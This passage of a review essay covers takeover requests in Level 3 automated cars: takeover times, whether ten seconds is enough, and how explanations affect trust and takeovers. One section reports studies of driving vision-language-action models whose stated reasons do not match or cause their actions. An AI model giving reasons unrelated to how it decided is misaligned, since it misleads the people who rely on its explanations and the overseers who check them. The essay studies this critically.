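The evidence for the effect of mood is not strong, however. After the takeover, participants rated how the film had made them feel, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that an alarming takeover could have affected their memory of it. They also suggest that a car could detect a negative mood and help the driver manage it, but one experiment with students at a desktop simulator is limited evidence for this.

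Five takeovers in the experiment ended in crashes, so Du and colleagues treated the minimum time to collision as not applicable for those takeovers. This is reasonable, but it leaves the five most dangerous takeovers out of the average for this measure of collision risk.

Kuehn and colleagues reported better driving than Gold and colleagues did. Some of Kuehn's participants had collisions or close calls after taking over, but these were about as common in the group that drove manually throughout. People leaving automation were no slower than the manual drivers to brake for a critical event right after the request. The most distracted drove somewhat more slowly afterwards, which suggests they were being cautious.

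The difference probably comes from the automation. In the Braunschweig simulator, the system kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and could brake to a stop until the person switched it off, so people had some choice about when to take over. In the BMW simulator, a crash was five or seven seconds away, and the automation ended as soon as the person touched the brake or turned the wheel. If this explanation is right, a car that keeps driving competently during the request improves takeover quality more than a few extra seconds would.

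### Slow responders

Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take far longer, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to the people most likely to crash. For this reason, Eriksson and Stanton argued that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

In the study by Li and colleagues, older participants who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about one person in twelve would take more than seven seconds and about one in eighty would exceed the ten seconds allowed. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars with one request per car each day would produce over 1,000 late responses daily, even though the average is less than half the time allowed.

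The slowest takeovers on real roads may take longer than experiments suggest. Zhang and colleagues note that a participant who never reacts has no takeover time, so researchers leave that person out of the average. Experiments also rarely include anyone drunk, ill or asleep, and a study of 30 alert volunteers cannot show what the slowest person in a thousand will do. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is unsuitable for estimating crash risk or setting a safe time budget, and they ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover so that others can study the slow ones.

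### Driving examiners in real traffic jams

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous event safely, but participants know that nobody can get hurt and may respond less urgently. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to be better at showing which conditions slow people down than at giving exact takeover times.

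In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on Dutch roads to find out what an examiner should look for in a candidate who uses a Level 3 system. The researchers, from Eindhoven, Delft and the CBR, the Dutch driver-testing organisation, studied eight professional assessors from the CBR. These assessors train driving examiners, and each drives more than 20,000 kilometres a year.

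The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, facing a screen with a live view of the road ahead. A professional driver hidden in the front imitated an automated lane keeping system in real traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. The assessors knew that name, so they may not have fully believed that the car was driving itself. They thought aloud throughout the drive and took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

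In sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They also took over 43 times without being asked, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic. Although they were free to look away, nearly all kept watching the road and checking the mirrors. When a request came, they looked all around the car and tried to work out why. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors behaved more like supervisors of a Level 2 system than users of a Level 3 one.

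Ordinary owners are unlikely to behave this way. Assessors watch traffic for a living, and one said his alertness was an occupational habit. Another said ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less. Talking continuously about the drive must also have kept the assessors' attention on it. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings.

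The study reports no takeover times, so it can't confirm or correct the simulator figures. It is useful because it describes what people who judge driving professionally consider a good takeover. They would want a candidate to check the mirrors, the blind spots and the road ahead before steering. Most participants in Gold and colleagues' experiment didn't look over their shoulders. A licensing test that measured only how fast candidates grabbed the wheel would favour those who skipped these checks.

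Bazilinskyy and colleagues also summarise other experiments on real roads. One found faster responses than in simulators, and two found that people responded faster over repeated rides. But a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. Similarly, Kuehn and colleagues' distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer. Simulator studies may therefore overestimate how long people need to act, but not how long they need to recover their attention.

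Manufacturers' records give much shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, from which they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. These records probably come from trained test drivers who were watching the road, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

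Ten seconds, the normal minimum under Regulation 157, is enough for most people who are awake to take the wheel and deal with a simple problem. Hua and colleagues report that Heinrich and colleagues (2025) tested ways of re-engaging drivers and found that ten seconds was enough to respond safely to a simple road blockage. Hua and colleagues also cite research suggesting that about seven seconds may be acceptable and that drivers perform best with more than ten.

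Ten seconds is not enough for everybody. Some of Kuehn and colleagues' participants had still not taken over by then, and the automation had to stop the car. This is consistent with Heinrich and colleagues' findings, because a blocked lane is easy to understand and an average driver can handle it well within ten seconds, even if a few people absorbed in a tablet are late. It also took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent of the Tetris players to first look at the mirror and the speedometer, so a person can take over in time and start driving without knowing what is behind them.

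More time would help some of these people, but experiments give little indication of how much. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of the eleven recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. Finding that seven seconds works better than four, for example, would not show that seven is enough. Wan and Wu avoided this problem by testing budgets of 3 to 60 seconds, and settled on ten as acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Yin and Pan asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

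Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what a person needs, then level off and slowly get worse. No one has yet measured this across the full range of budgets. If the request comes long before there is anything to see, the person may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. An early request can also annoy someone who would have driven just as well with less notice, so the best budget for safety may differ from the best one for comfort.

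They would prefer the car to adapt the time budget to the person and the situation by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer, the spare time for completing the manoeuvre. Across the studies in their table that reported takeover times, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget left another 6.00 seconds. The same researchers develop this idea in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which concentrates on the buffer.

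Adapting the warning time to what the person is doing works best when the car can predict well in advance that it will reach the limit of its automation, as it can with an exit. It can then give 20 seconds to someone reading a tablet and 10 to someone already watching the road. With a sudden obstacle, the range of the sensors and the speed of the car determine the time available, so the car can't adjust it to the person.

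A time budget of this size is too short for someone who has been asleep. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, a 2025 simulator study at the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB, nine people took over in their own time after a nap, over 33 drives. The study concerned Level 4, where the occupant may sleep, and found that taking over took minutes. A Level 3 user who dozes off against the rules would be in the same condition but would have only ten seconds before the car begins to stop.

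## What the car can explain, and when

Someone who has ten seconds to take over spends part of that time working out why the car issued the takeover request. An explanation can reduce this work, but hearing or reading it also takes time.

When the car slows down for roadworks, the auxiliary driver most needs to know which lane is closed, because they may have to steer around the cones within seconds. A passenger in the back mainly wants to know that nothing is wrong. An engineer wants to know how confidently the software classified the orange shapes as cones, and which other paths it rejected. An accident investigator needs a full record with times.

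Researchers have rarely designed explanations specifically for auxiliary drivers. Omeiza and colleagues tabulate 20 earlier works, and the key to their table includes a code for auxiliary drivers, but the entries record only the broad class of audience (end-users, developers or regulators). Ten of the 20 list end-users, which could mean anyone from an auxiliary driver to a pedestrian. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), a later review of 135 papers, found that only 67 named an intended audience. Most of the work concerned Levels 4 and 5, with little on Level 3.

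### Questions, detail and delivery

Omeiza and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer. The car can answer "What are you doing?" with a description, but "Why did you do that?" requires a cause. To answer "Why did you not do something else?", the car must compare its choice with an alternative. "What would you do if...?" is about circumstances that haven't arisen. Only four of the 20 works in the table had explanations that could answer a "what if" question, and only two had explanations that could answer a "why not" question.

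"Why not" questions deserve more attention, because people tend to ask them when the car does something unexpected. The answer can also matter for safety. If the car didn't leave a closed lane because a lorry was alongside, the person taking over needs to know the lorry is there.

Explanations can also vary in detail. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues use three layers. The first gives the car's current action, such as stopping. The second adds the reason, such as a red light. The third adds what is likely to happen next and how uncertain the system is, for example that a crowded crossing may delay the car after the light changes. An auxiliary driver who has been reading may benefit most from the third layer, because it helps them predict what the traffic will do.

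Speech leaves the eyes free to watch the road, but the listener has to wait for each word. Text lets people skip to the part they need, but reading it on a low dashboard display takes their eyes off the traffic. A head-up display, which shows information in the driver's line of sight, reduces this problem. Versions that cover the whole windscreen are mostly prototypes, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn that they could clutter the view.

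Engineers often use heatmaps, which colour the parts of a camera image that most influenced a neural network. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, doubts that a heatmap could get a driver to respond at once. A red patch over some cones shows that they influenced the network, but not what the driver should do about them.

The car can deliver a fixed message or let the person ask follow-up questions. A conversation gives people only the detail they want, but it takes longer. Only one of the 20 works in Omeiza and colleagues' table used conversational explanations, and its intended audience was developers.

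### Before the trip, on the road and afterwards

Before a trip, there is plenty of time for a manual or demonstration to explain how the system works, where it works and how it should behave. This can help the person decide whether to switch it on, and teach them rules that drivers often get wrong, such as whether the car keeps steering after they brake. It is also a good time for "what if" questions, because nobody has to act on the answers immediately. If the car has data on roadworks along the route, it can show them before the trip starts so that the person can choose a task that is easy to interrupt.

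While the car is driving, the person can respond to an explanation by looking up, putting the tablet away or carrying on as before. Explaining every stop and lane change may reassure a new user, but Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that it soon becomes overwhelming. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that cuts back on minor messages and makes its alerts more urgent when the driver is distracted. One of its sample messages is just "Sharp curve in 600 feet".

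The most useful message at this stage is probably that the system is becoming less certain, for instance because fog is thickening. This message gives the person a chance to start watching the road before a takeover request. But the person is free to ignore it, so the car still has to issue a takeover request if it reaches its limit.

When the car asks the person to take over, the value of an explanation depends on what they can see for themselves. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe three sources of critical situations: faults inside the vehicle, known limits such as roadworks or fog, and unexpected events such as another car cutting in. A fault inside the vehicle may leave no visible sign on the road, and the person may take the request for a false alarm, so even two words about a sensor failure would help. An explanation adds little when the person can already see the cause, such as a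 crash.

An explanation given after a manoeuvre can help the person decide whether to switch the system on again and whether to report a fault. Omeiza and colleagues propose storing the data so that people can either request a log for a chosen period or ask one question at a time. An investigator would want the log, while an owner startled by sudden braking would probably prefer to ask a question. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues found little research on explaining critical events to users afterwards.

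### Roadworks with ten seconds left

Suppose a commuter is reading on a tablet while the car drives at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The car detects that roadworks have closed the lane ahead and issues a takeover request. In ten seconds it will begin an automatic stop. The table shows what the car could say in that time, assuming it speaks 2.5 words a second.

| Form | Spoken message | Words | Speaking time | Time left |
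|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | "Take over. Roadworks ahead." | 4 | 1.6 s | 8.4 s |
| What, with the lane | "Take over. Right lane closed ahead." | 6 | 2.4 s | 7.6 s |
| Why | "Take over because roadworks have closed this lane and the system cannot read the markings." | 15 | 6.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Why not | "The system did not change lanes itself because it could not read the temporary lane markings." | 16 | 6.4 s | 3.6 s |
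| What if | "If nobody takes over, the car will brake and stop in this lane." | 13 | 5.2 s | 4.8 s |
| All three layers of detail | "Take over. The right lane is closed for roadworks, the system cannot read the temporary markings, and traffic will be slow for the next two kilometres." | 26 | 10.4 s | None |

The car starts to brake before the full explanation has finished playing. Even the fifteen-word "why" takes six seconds, and the car travels 100 metres in that time.

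The commuter can take over before the message ends, and many people would, since Liang and colleagues give an average takeover time of under three seconds. The order of the words therefore matters as much as their number. The commuter learns that the right lane is closed after two seconds in the six-word message, but only after 3.2 seconds in the "why" message, when an average driver might already be steering.

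Spoken requests in research are often wordier than this. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulator study of takeovers for a pedestrian or a crash, used a message that began "Please take control of the vehicle and continue". Those eight words alone would take 3.2 seconds at 2.5 words a second. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues quote a 21-word sample warning about busy intersections, which would take 8.4 seconds. A warning that long is acceptable if the car can give it a minute ahead, but too long for an urgent request.

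Adding "Move left" would take less than a second, but the commuter may follow the instruction without checking the mirror, a check that people in takeover experiments often skip anyway. If the sensors have detected a lorry in the next lane, "Lorry on left" would be a better use of the time. It takes 1.2 seconds and tells the commuter something they could easily miss, whereas the trouble with the lane markings makes no difference to what they should do next.

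A picture could save more time. The car could say "Take over" while a head-up display shows the road with its right lane crossed out. The car can give a longer explanation once the commuter is past the roadworks and wants to know why they had to take over.

A conversation would leave the commuter too little time to take over. Asking "Why do I have to take over?" takes 2.8 seconds, and the fifteen-word answer takes another six. Even if the car replied instantly, the commuter would have 1.2 seconds left.

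### Explanations from the planner's own rules

The most direct way to explain a car's decision is to record how the car made it. In many automated cars, one part of the software detects objects, another plans a path and a third operates the controls. A planner that compares several paths can record the ones it rejected and the rule each one broke.

In the roadworks example, the list might show that staying in the lane would hit the cones and that changing lanes failed because the software couldn't locate the temporary markings. With no acceptable path left, the car issued a takeover request. The software answers a "why" question from the recorded rules. To answer a "why not", it looks up the alternative path and reports where that path failed. For a "what if", it changes one input, for example by removing the lorry, and runs the planner again.

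Omeiza and colleagues describe XAI-PLAN, a general planning tool that lets the user suggest a different action. The tool builds a plan around that action and compares that plan with its own. The output still needs translating into ordinary language before a driver could use it.

In his thesis, Omeiza generated explanations from decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple tests that an auditor can follow. The trees linked a vehicle's actions to its surroundings and the rules of the road. In one case study, the tree-based model predicted the vehicle's action correctly 75 percent of the time, and was most accurate for stopping and moving off. However, such a tree is separate from the driver or planner controlling the vehicle, which may have chosen the action on a different basis.

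### Models trained to describe driving

A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering has no list of rules to report. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a model to write explanations. They paid online workers to watch driving videos and record each action and its reason separately. For example, a worker might write that the car is moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The dataset, BDD-X, has about 7,000 videos of roughly 40 seconds each.

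The workers who wrote the explanations saw only the road and had to guess why the driver had acted. A model trained on their sentences learns which reasons people find plausible for a scene. Omeiza and colleagues consider this a major limitation of the field, because nearly all driving datasets lack the internal data needed to check a stated reason against the decision. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes later systems, such as ADAPT and DriveGPT4, that also generate descriptions and reasons from video.

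Newer models, which researchers call vision-language-action models, produce the text and the path together. A prominent example is *Alpamayo-R1*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025). *Alpamayo-R1* aims for reasons that name a specific cause and lead to a specific decision. It criticises earlier training data for vague advice to "be cautious" and for reasons that cite events later in the video, which the driver could not have known about.

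*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces how the openly released version works. That version takes the latest four images from each of four cameras and the car's movements over the past 1.6 seconds. A language model then writes a reason piece by piece. A second network produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It starts with random steering and acceleration values and refines them in ten rounds, using the language model's internal record of the scene and the text.

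NVIDIA reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds in a test car. Jeon and colleagues found that it takes longer as the text grows. Generating a sentence is still much quicker than speaking it, so the commuter spends almost all of the six seconds listening.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. It can be unfaithful even when everything in it is true. For example, low sun might dazzle the camera just as the car reaches the roadworks, so the car asks the commuter to take over. If the message cites the cones instead, which are in plain view, the commuter will believe it and may switch the system on again after the last cone, while still driving into the sun.

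Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which gives the actual grounds for a decision, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. A model may drive better after training with written reasons and still decide on grounds other than those it gives. They test for faithfulness by changing the stated cause. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

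An early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found that removing the written reasoning made little difference to how well driving models planned, while removing information about the car's motion and route made their planning much worse. The paper suggests that the reasoning may be a by-product of training. But it compared models trained with different information, so it did not test whether a single trained model acts on the text it writes.

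Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this directly in four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They rewrote each model's reason so that it called for a different manoeuvre, then measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase to allow for the effect of new wording alone. They also blanked out the cameras to get a scale for comparison.

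Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but these moved its path at most 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more strongly to missing text or meaningless filler than to a change in meaning.

The researchers then checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its text. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. In one failure they illustrate, which is close to the commuter's situation, the text announced a nudge to the right to clear construction barricades. The check is rather crude for small movements because it uses only the side on which the path ends. A car that moves slightly right on a road curving left can still end up to the left of where it started, so the low score may exaggerate the mismatch.

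The direction AutoVLA stated in its text matched its path in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. The two most likely match because both follow from the same images and route instructions. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the stated reason caused the manoeuvre.

Models can respond to reasons in some settings. In *CARE Drive* (2026), researchers gave a vision-language model human reasons for deciding whether to overtake a cyclist. Its choices shifted with the circumstances, and it was more likely to overtake when another vehicle was waiting behind. People supplied these reasons, however, and a model may treat its own sentences differently.

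Models are particularly weak at "what if" questions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if they changed. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car now, a pedestrian beside the crossing could soon affect it, and a parked car off to the side does not. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly. Most questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored nearly half, and four models did worse than that. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to produce better paths.

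Training can make the car's explanations somewhat more faithful. Foutter and colleagues built a second model that checks whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the final path, and used its scores as a reward in training. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 percent over the best existing method of matching words to actions. They acknowledge that an explanation can pass every check and still be a justification for a decision made some other way.

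Another option is to make the stated facts control the car. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a language model fill in a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Fixed rules then removed any path that contradicted the sheet. Every change could therefore be traced to a stated fact, but that fact could be wrong. The model missed about a third of the red lights in real images before a final round of training aimed at its most common errors. It was also unclear whether using the facts improved the driving, because changing the same paths without consulting them gave a similar result within the margin of error.

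For an urgent takeover request, a carmaker can avoid most of these problems by not using a language model. UN Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers to declare what triggers a request, so they could record a short phrase for each type of situation, such as "Right lane closed ahead", and have the trigger play it. The phrase would give the real cause of the request, although it would be wrong if the sensors had misread the road. A language model could still answer questions before or after the trip, when a person has time to doubt the answer.

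## What experiments show about explanations and takeovers

A short phrase such as "Right lane closed ahead" is worth adding to a takeover request if people who hear it take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Few experiments have tested whether they do. Most measure how people feel about a car that explains its actions, and in many of them the participants never drive. These experiments show fairly consistently that people like early explanations and that mistaken ones lower their confidence in the car. The evidence that explanations improve takeovers is much weaker.

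### Calibrated trust

An explanation can affect four things that are easy to confuse:

- Liking: how pleasant or useful people find the explanation.
- Trust: how far they expect the car to serve them well when something could go wrong.
- Understanding: whether they know what the car is doing and what is around it.
- Takeover performance: how quickly and how well they drive after a request.

An improvement in enjoyment, trust or takeover time does not guarantee an improvement in the others. A person can enjoy a car's spoken explanations and trust the car completely but still take over late.

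People can also trust a system too much. Their trust is calibrated when they rely on the system as much as its abilities justify. Suppose a commuter's car can handle traffic jams but not roadworks. A commuter with calibrated trust reads in the jam and puts the tablet away when a sign announces roadworks. One who trusts the car too much keeps reading or falls asleep. One who trusts it too little keeps both hands near the wheel throughout the jam or never switches the system on.

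A questionnaire that measures only how much people trust a car doesn't show whether their trust is justified. To find out, researchers have to compare how much people rely on the car with what it can do. If an explanation raises trust equally in a reliable car and an unreliable one, it leaves the people in the unreliable car worse off.

Explanations are only one way to calibrate trust. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car had clearly shown its limits. They also cite a 2017 study by Payre and colleagues in which trained drivers had better calibrated trust than untrained ones and reacted faster in emergencies.

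### Actions, reasons or both

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should say when it acts by itself. Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. They steered, accelerated and braked themselves, but the car braked automatically when a collision was imminent, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. Just before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A control group heard nothing.

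The students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely, averaging 1.06. But the combined message also produced more negative feelings, and students preferred hearing the reason alone.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. The researchers think the combined message was unpleasant because it gave drivers two things to process at once.

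The safety result could be due to chance, because only one of the six measures differed significantly. That was the number of times drivers ran over the road edge; the other measures included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The students were also driving throughout, with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Someone who looks up from a tablet at Level 3 has to work out much more than why the car has just braked, so an explanation might help them more, or they might not have time to take it in.

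### Before the manoeuvre or after it

The timing of an explanation seems to matter at least as much as its content. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected things, such as changing its route.

On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third, it explained within a second after acting. On a fourth, it explained what it intended to do and then asked permission.

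Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them, and they preferred that car to one that gave no explanation. But when the researchers averaged trust across the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking permission did not help much either, and participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained first.

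Explanations made no significant difference to anxiety or mental workload. There was little room for improvement, since anxiety averaged 2.59 on a seven-point scale and workload 3.50 out of 20. People have little reason to worry when the car always drives well and they never have to do anything.

The experiment used different events for each kind of explanation, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events rather than the timing. For example, the car explained beforehand that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle, but explained afterwards that it had changed lanes around an obstruction.

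Du and colleagues note that their result fits earlier experiments. Three studies at lower levels of automation found that explanations given before an action improved people's attitudes to the car, while a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues found that an explanation given afterwards did not increase trust.

In a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues, 40 people in a simulated car with conditional automation each had to take over three times, which makes the study more relevant to an auxiliary driver. The cause of the request was more obvious in some cases than in others. Half the participants received an explanation of the cause afterwards, and the other half did not.

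The people who received explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeover requests. However, they were no more accepting of the car, and their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while trust in the group without explanations did not change.

A carmaker might see the fall in trust as a failure, but it could equally mean that people's trust now better matches what the car can do. Someone who learns that the car handed back control because of roadworks knows about a real limit and has a reason to pay more attention the next time they see cones. The study doesn't show which reading is right, because the researchers asked people how much they trusted the car but did not test whether they relied on it more sensibly. An explanation given after a takeover can only improve later ones.

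Comparing the two studies also doesn't prove that timing made the difference, because one used Level 4 and the other conditional automation, and only Körber and colleagues made people take over driving. Having to stop what you are doing and take the wheel may limit how much any explanation can raise your opinion of the car.

### Explanations alongside a takeover request

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) studied a situation much like the commuter's at the roadworks. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them towards a construction zone in a city. Another road user ahead of them was behaving dangerously, for example by swerving between lanes. A beep 15 seconds before the construction zone signalled them to take over.

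Each person experienced four versions of the request. In two of them, the car also spoke 15 seconds before the beep, giving either a general notice that a request was coming or that notice plus an explanation. Afterwards, participants ranked the versions and rated how much time pressure they had felt.

| What people heard | Average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
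| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, followed by an explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| General notice, then the beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice and explanation, then the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Nobody ranked the beep alone first, and 16 people ranked it last. Thirteen preferred the notice with an explanation, but most of the improvement in average rank came from the notice itself. Adding an explanation improved the average rank by only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The average time pressure more than doubled, although with so few participants that difference is only suggestive. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

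The explanations were long. The one about the swerving car is 35 words long in English translation. It describes the car's lane changes, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and only then mentions the construction zone. At 2.5 words a second, it would take 14 seconds, almost the whole time between the beep and the construction zone. One participant knew that the beep was a signal to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Eight people said that even the early explanation took too long or contained too much.

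The experiment shows that a long explanation works poorly with a takeover request, but it does not show whether a six-word explanation would work better. Wiehr and colleagues also reported rankings, questionnaires and interviews about liking, trust and workload, but no takeover times, although their participants had to take over.

In a 2021 experiment on Level 3 takeovers led by Na Du, drivers rated the system as easier to use and more useful when it told them what the car would do next, whether or not it also gave the reason for the takeover request. These ratings don't establish that the information improved their driving.

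People can also feel informed without understanding the situation better. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of adding information to a take-over request with a version that added none. The 225 participants took part online and watched on a monitor. They rated the versions with information more highly, but abstract information did not improve their objectively measured situation awareness. This casts some doubt on the self-reported understanding in the study by Körber and colleagues. However, the online participants had no car to control and may not have searched the scene as a driver would.

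### Vague explanations and wrong ones

Cars will sometimes give wrong explanations, and carmakers can hide some of these errors by making the explanations vague. For example, the announcement "vehicle" is correct whether the object is a van or a bus.

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford experiment that tested whether vague explanations make people feel safer. Thirty-nine people wore virtual-reality headsets and took three drives of about four minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. They sat behind a wheel but could not take over, and 11 of them had no driving licence.

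The car drove correctly on all three drives, but its explanations differed. On one drive they were vague, using "road user" for a pedestrian and "vehicle" for a bicycle or van, and leaving out the colour of traffic lights. On the other two they were specific, but some were wrong. On one of these drives, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, for instance identifying a car as a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, with errors such as identifying a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green light as switched off.

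| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were wrong 5 percent of the time. When half of the specific explanations were wrong, people felt less safe than when 5 percent were wrong, and more anxious than on either of the other drives. They also wanted to take over significantly more than when the explanations were vague, but the difference from the drive with 5 percent errors was not significant.

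This anxiety only makes the ride worse for a passenger, since the car was driving well and the passenger could do nothing. It could be useful to an auxiliary driver, though. A car that can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist may soon encounter something it can't handle, and a person who has noticed this is more likely to be watching the road. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions instead. In a Level 3 car, that checking might prepare someone to take over.

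Vague explanations remove this warning because they sound just as correct when the car's perception is poor, so people can go on feeling safe without good reason. Omeiza and colleagues instead recommend telling people how confident the system is and what its limits are.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which 232 people in the United States watched short videos of a simulated automated car. The events ranged from passing roadworks to avoiding a collision with an erratic driver. Each participant saw nine events, each with three different explanations: one that was accurate, one that described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason for it, and one that got both wrong. The driving was lawful and identical in all three versions.

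Wrong explanations lowered people's comfort, their satisfaction with the explanation, their willingness to rely on the car and their opinion of its driving, even though the driving was the same. Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reports average confidence in the car's driving: 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 when the explanation gave a wrong reason and 2.84 when it also misstated the car's action. Errors had a larger negative effect when people judged the situation to be more harmful.

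Whether people were right to lose confidence depends on whether errors in the explanation have the same causes as errors in the driving. If the sentence reports what the planner acted on, an error means the planner acted on false information, and people can reasonably expect worse driving later. But if a separate language model wrote the sentence, the error may have almost nothing to do with the driving, and people who switch the automation off because of it may be distrusting a system that works.

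Kaufman's participants were also watching the road, so they could see that an explanation was wrong. A real auxiliary driver who is reading a book can't check it this way. Kaufman and colleagues cite research outside driving in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system. An auxiliary driver who has just looked up may also believe a wrong explanation and search the wrong lane for an obstacle.

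### People with no duty to drive

At Level 5, nobody has to act on an explanation, so its main purpose is comfort. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) studied 36 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a Level 5 car. On the first drive, the car gave no explanations and the participants had no controls. On the second, they had two buttons, one that told the car to be more careful and one that reversed its decision, for example by making it stop when it had been about to continue. On the last drive, they kept the buttons and the car also explained its actions, in speech for half of the participants and in text for the others.

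Speech and text produced similar results. People who heard the explanations gave trust scores 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read them, and pressed the buttons about once more on average. Neither difference was statistically significant. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The plausible range for the difference in trust ran from 0.42 points lower with speech to 0.88 points higher.

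Thirty-two of the 36 participants found the last drive the most comfortable. However, they all took the drives in the same order, so by then they had got used to the car and practised with the buttons. Twelve participants preferred having neither buttons nor explanations to having buttons alone. They may have found it more burdensome than comforting to be able to intervene without knowing what the car was doing.

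The simulated car never needed help, so button presses in the thesis count as unnecessary, and fewer is better. In a Level 3 car, the same restraint could be dangerous, because someone who doesn't intervene when a calm voice has explained everything will also fail to intervene when the car makes a mistake. A design that works well for Level 5 passengers could therefore encourage people who are supposed to be ready to drive to trust the car too much.

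### Advice from a language model

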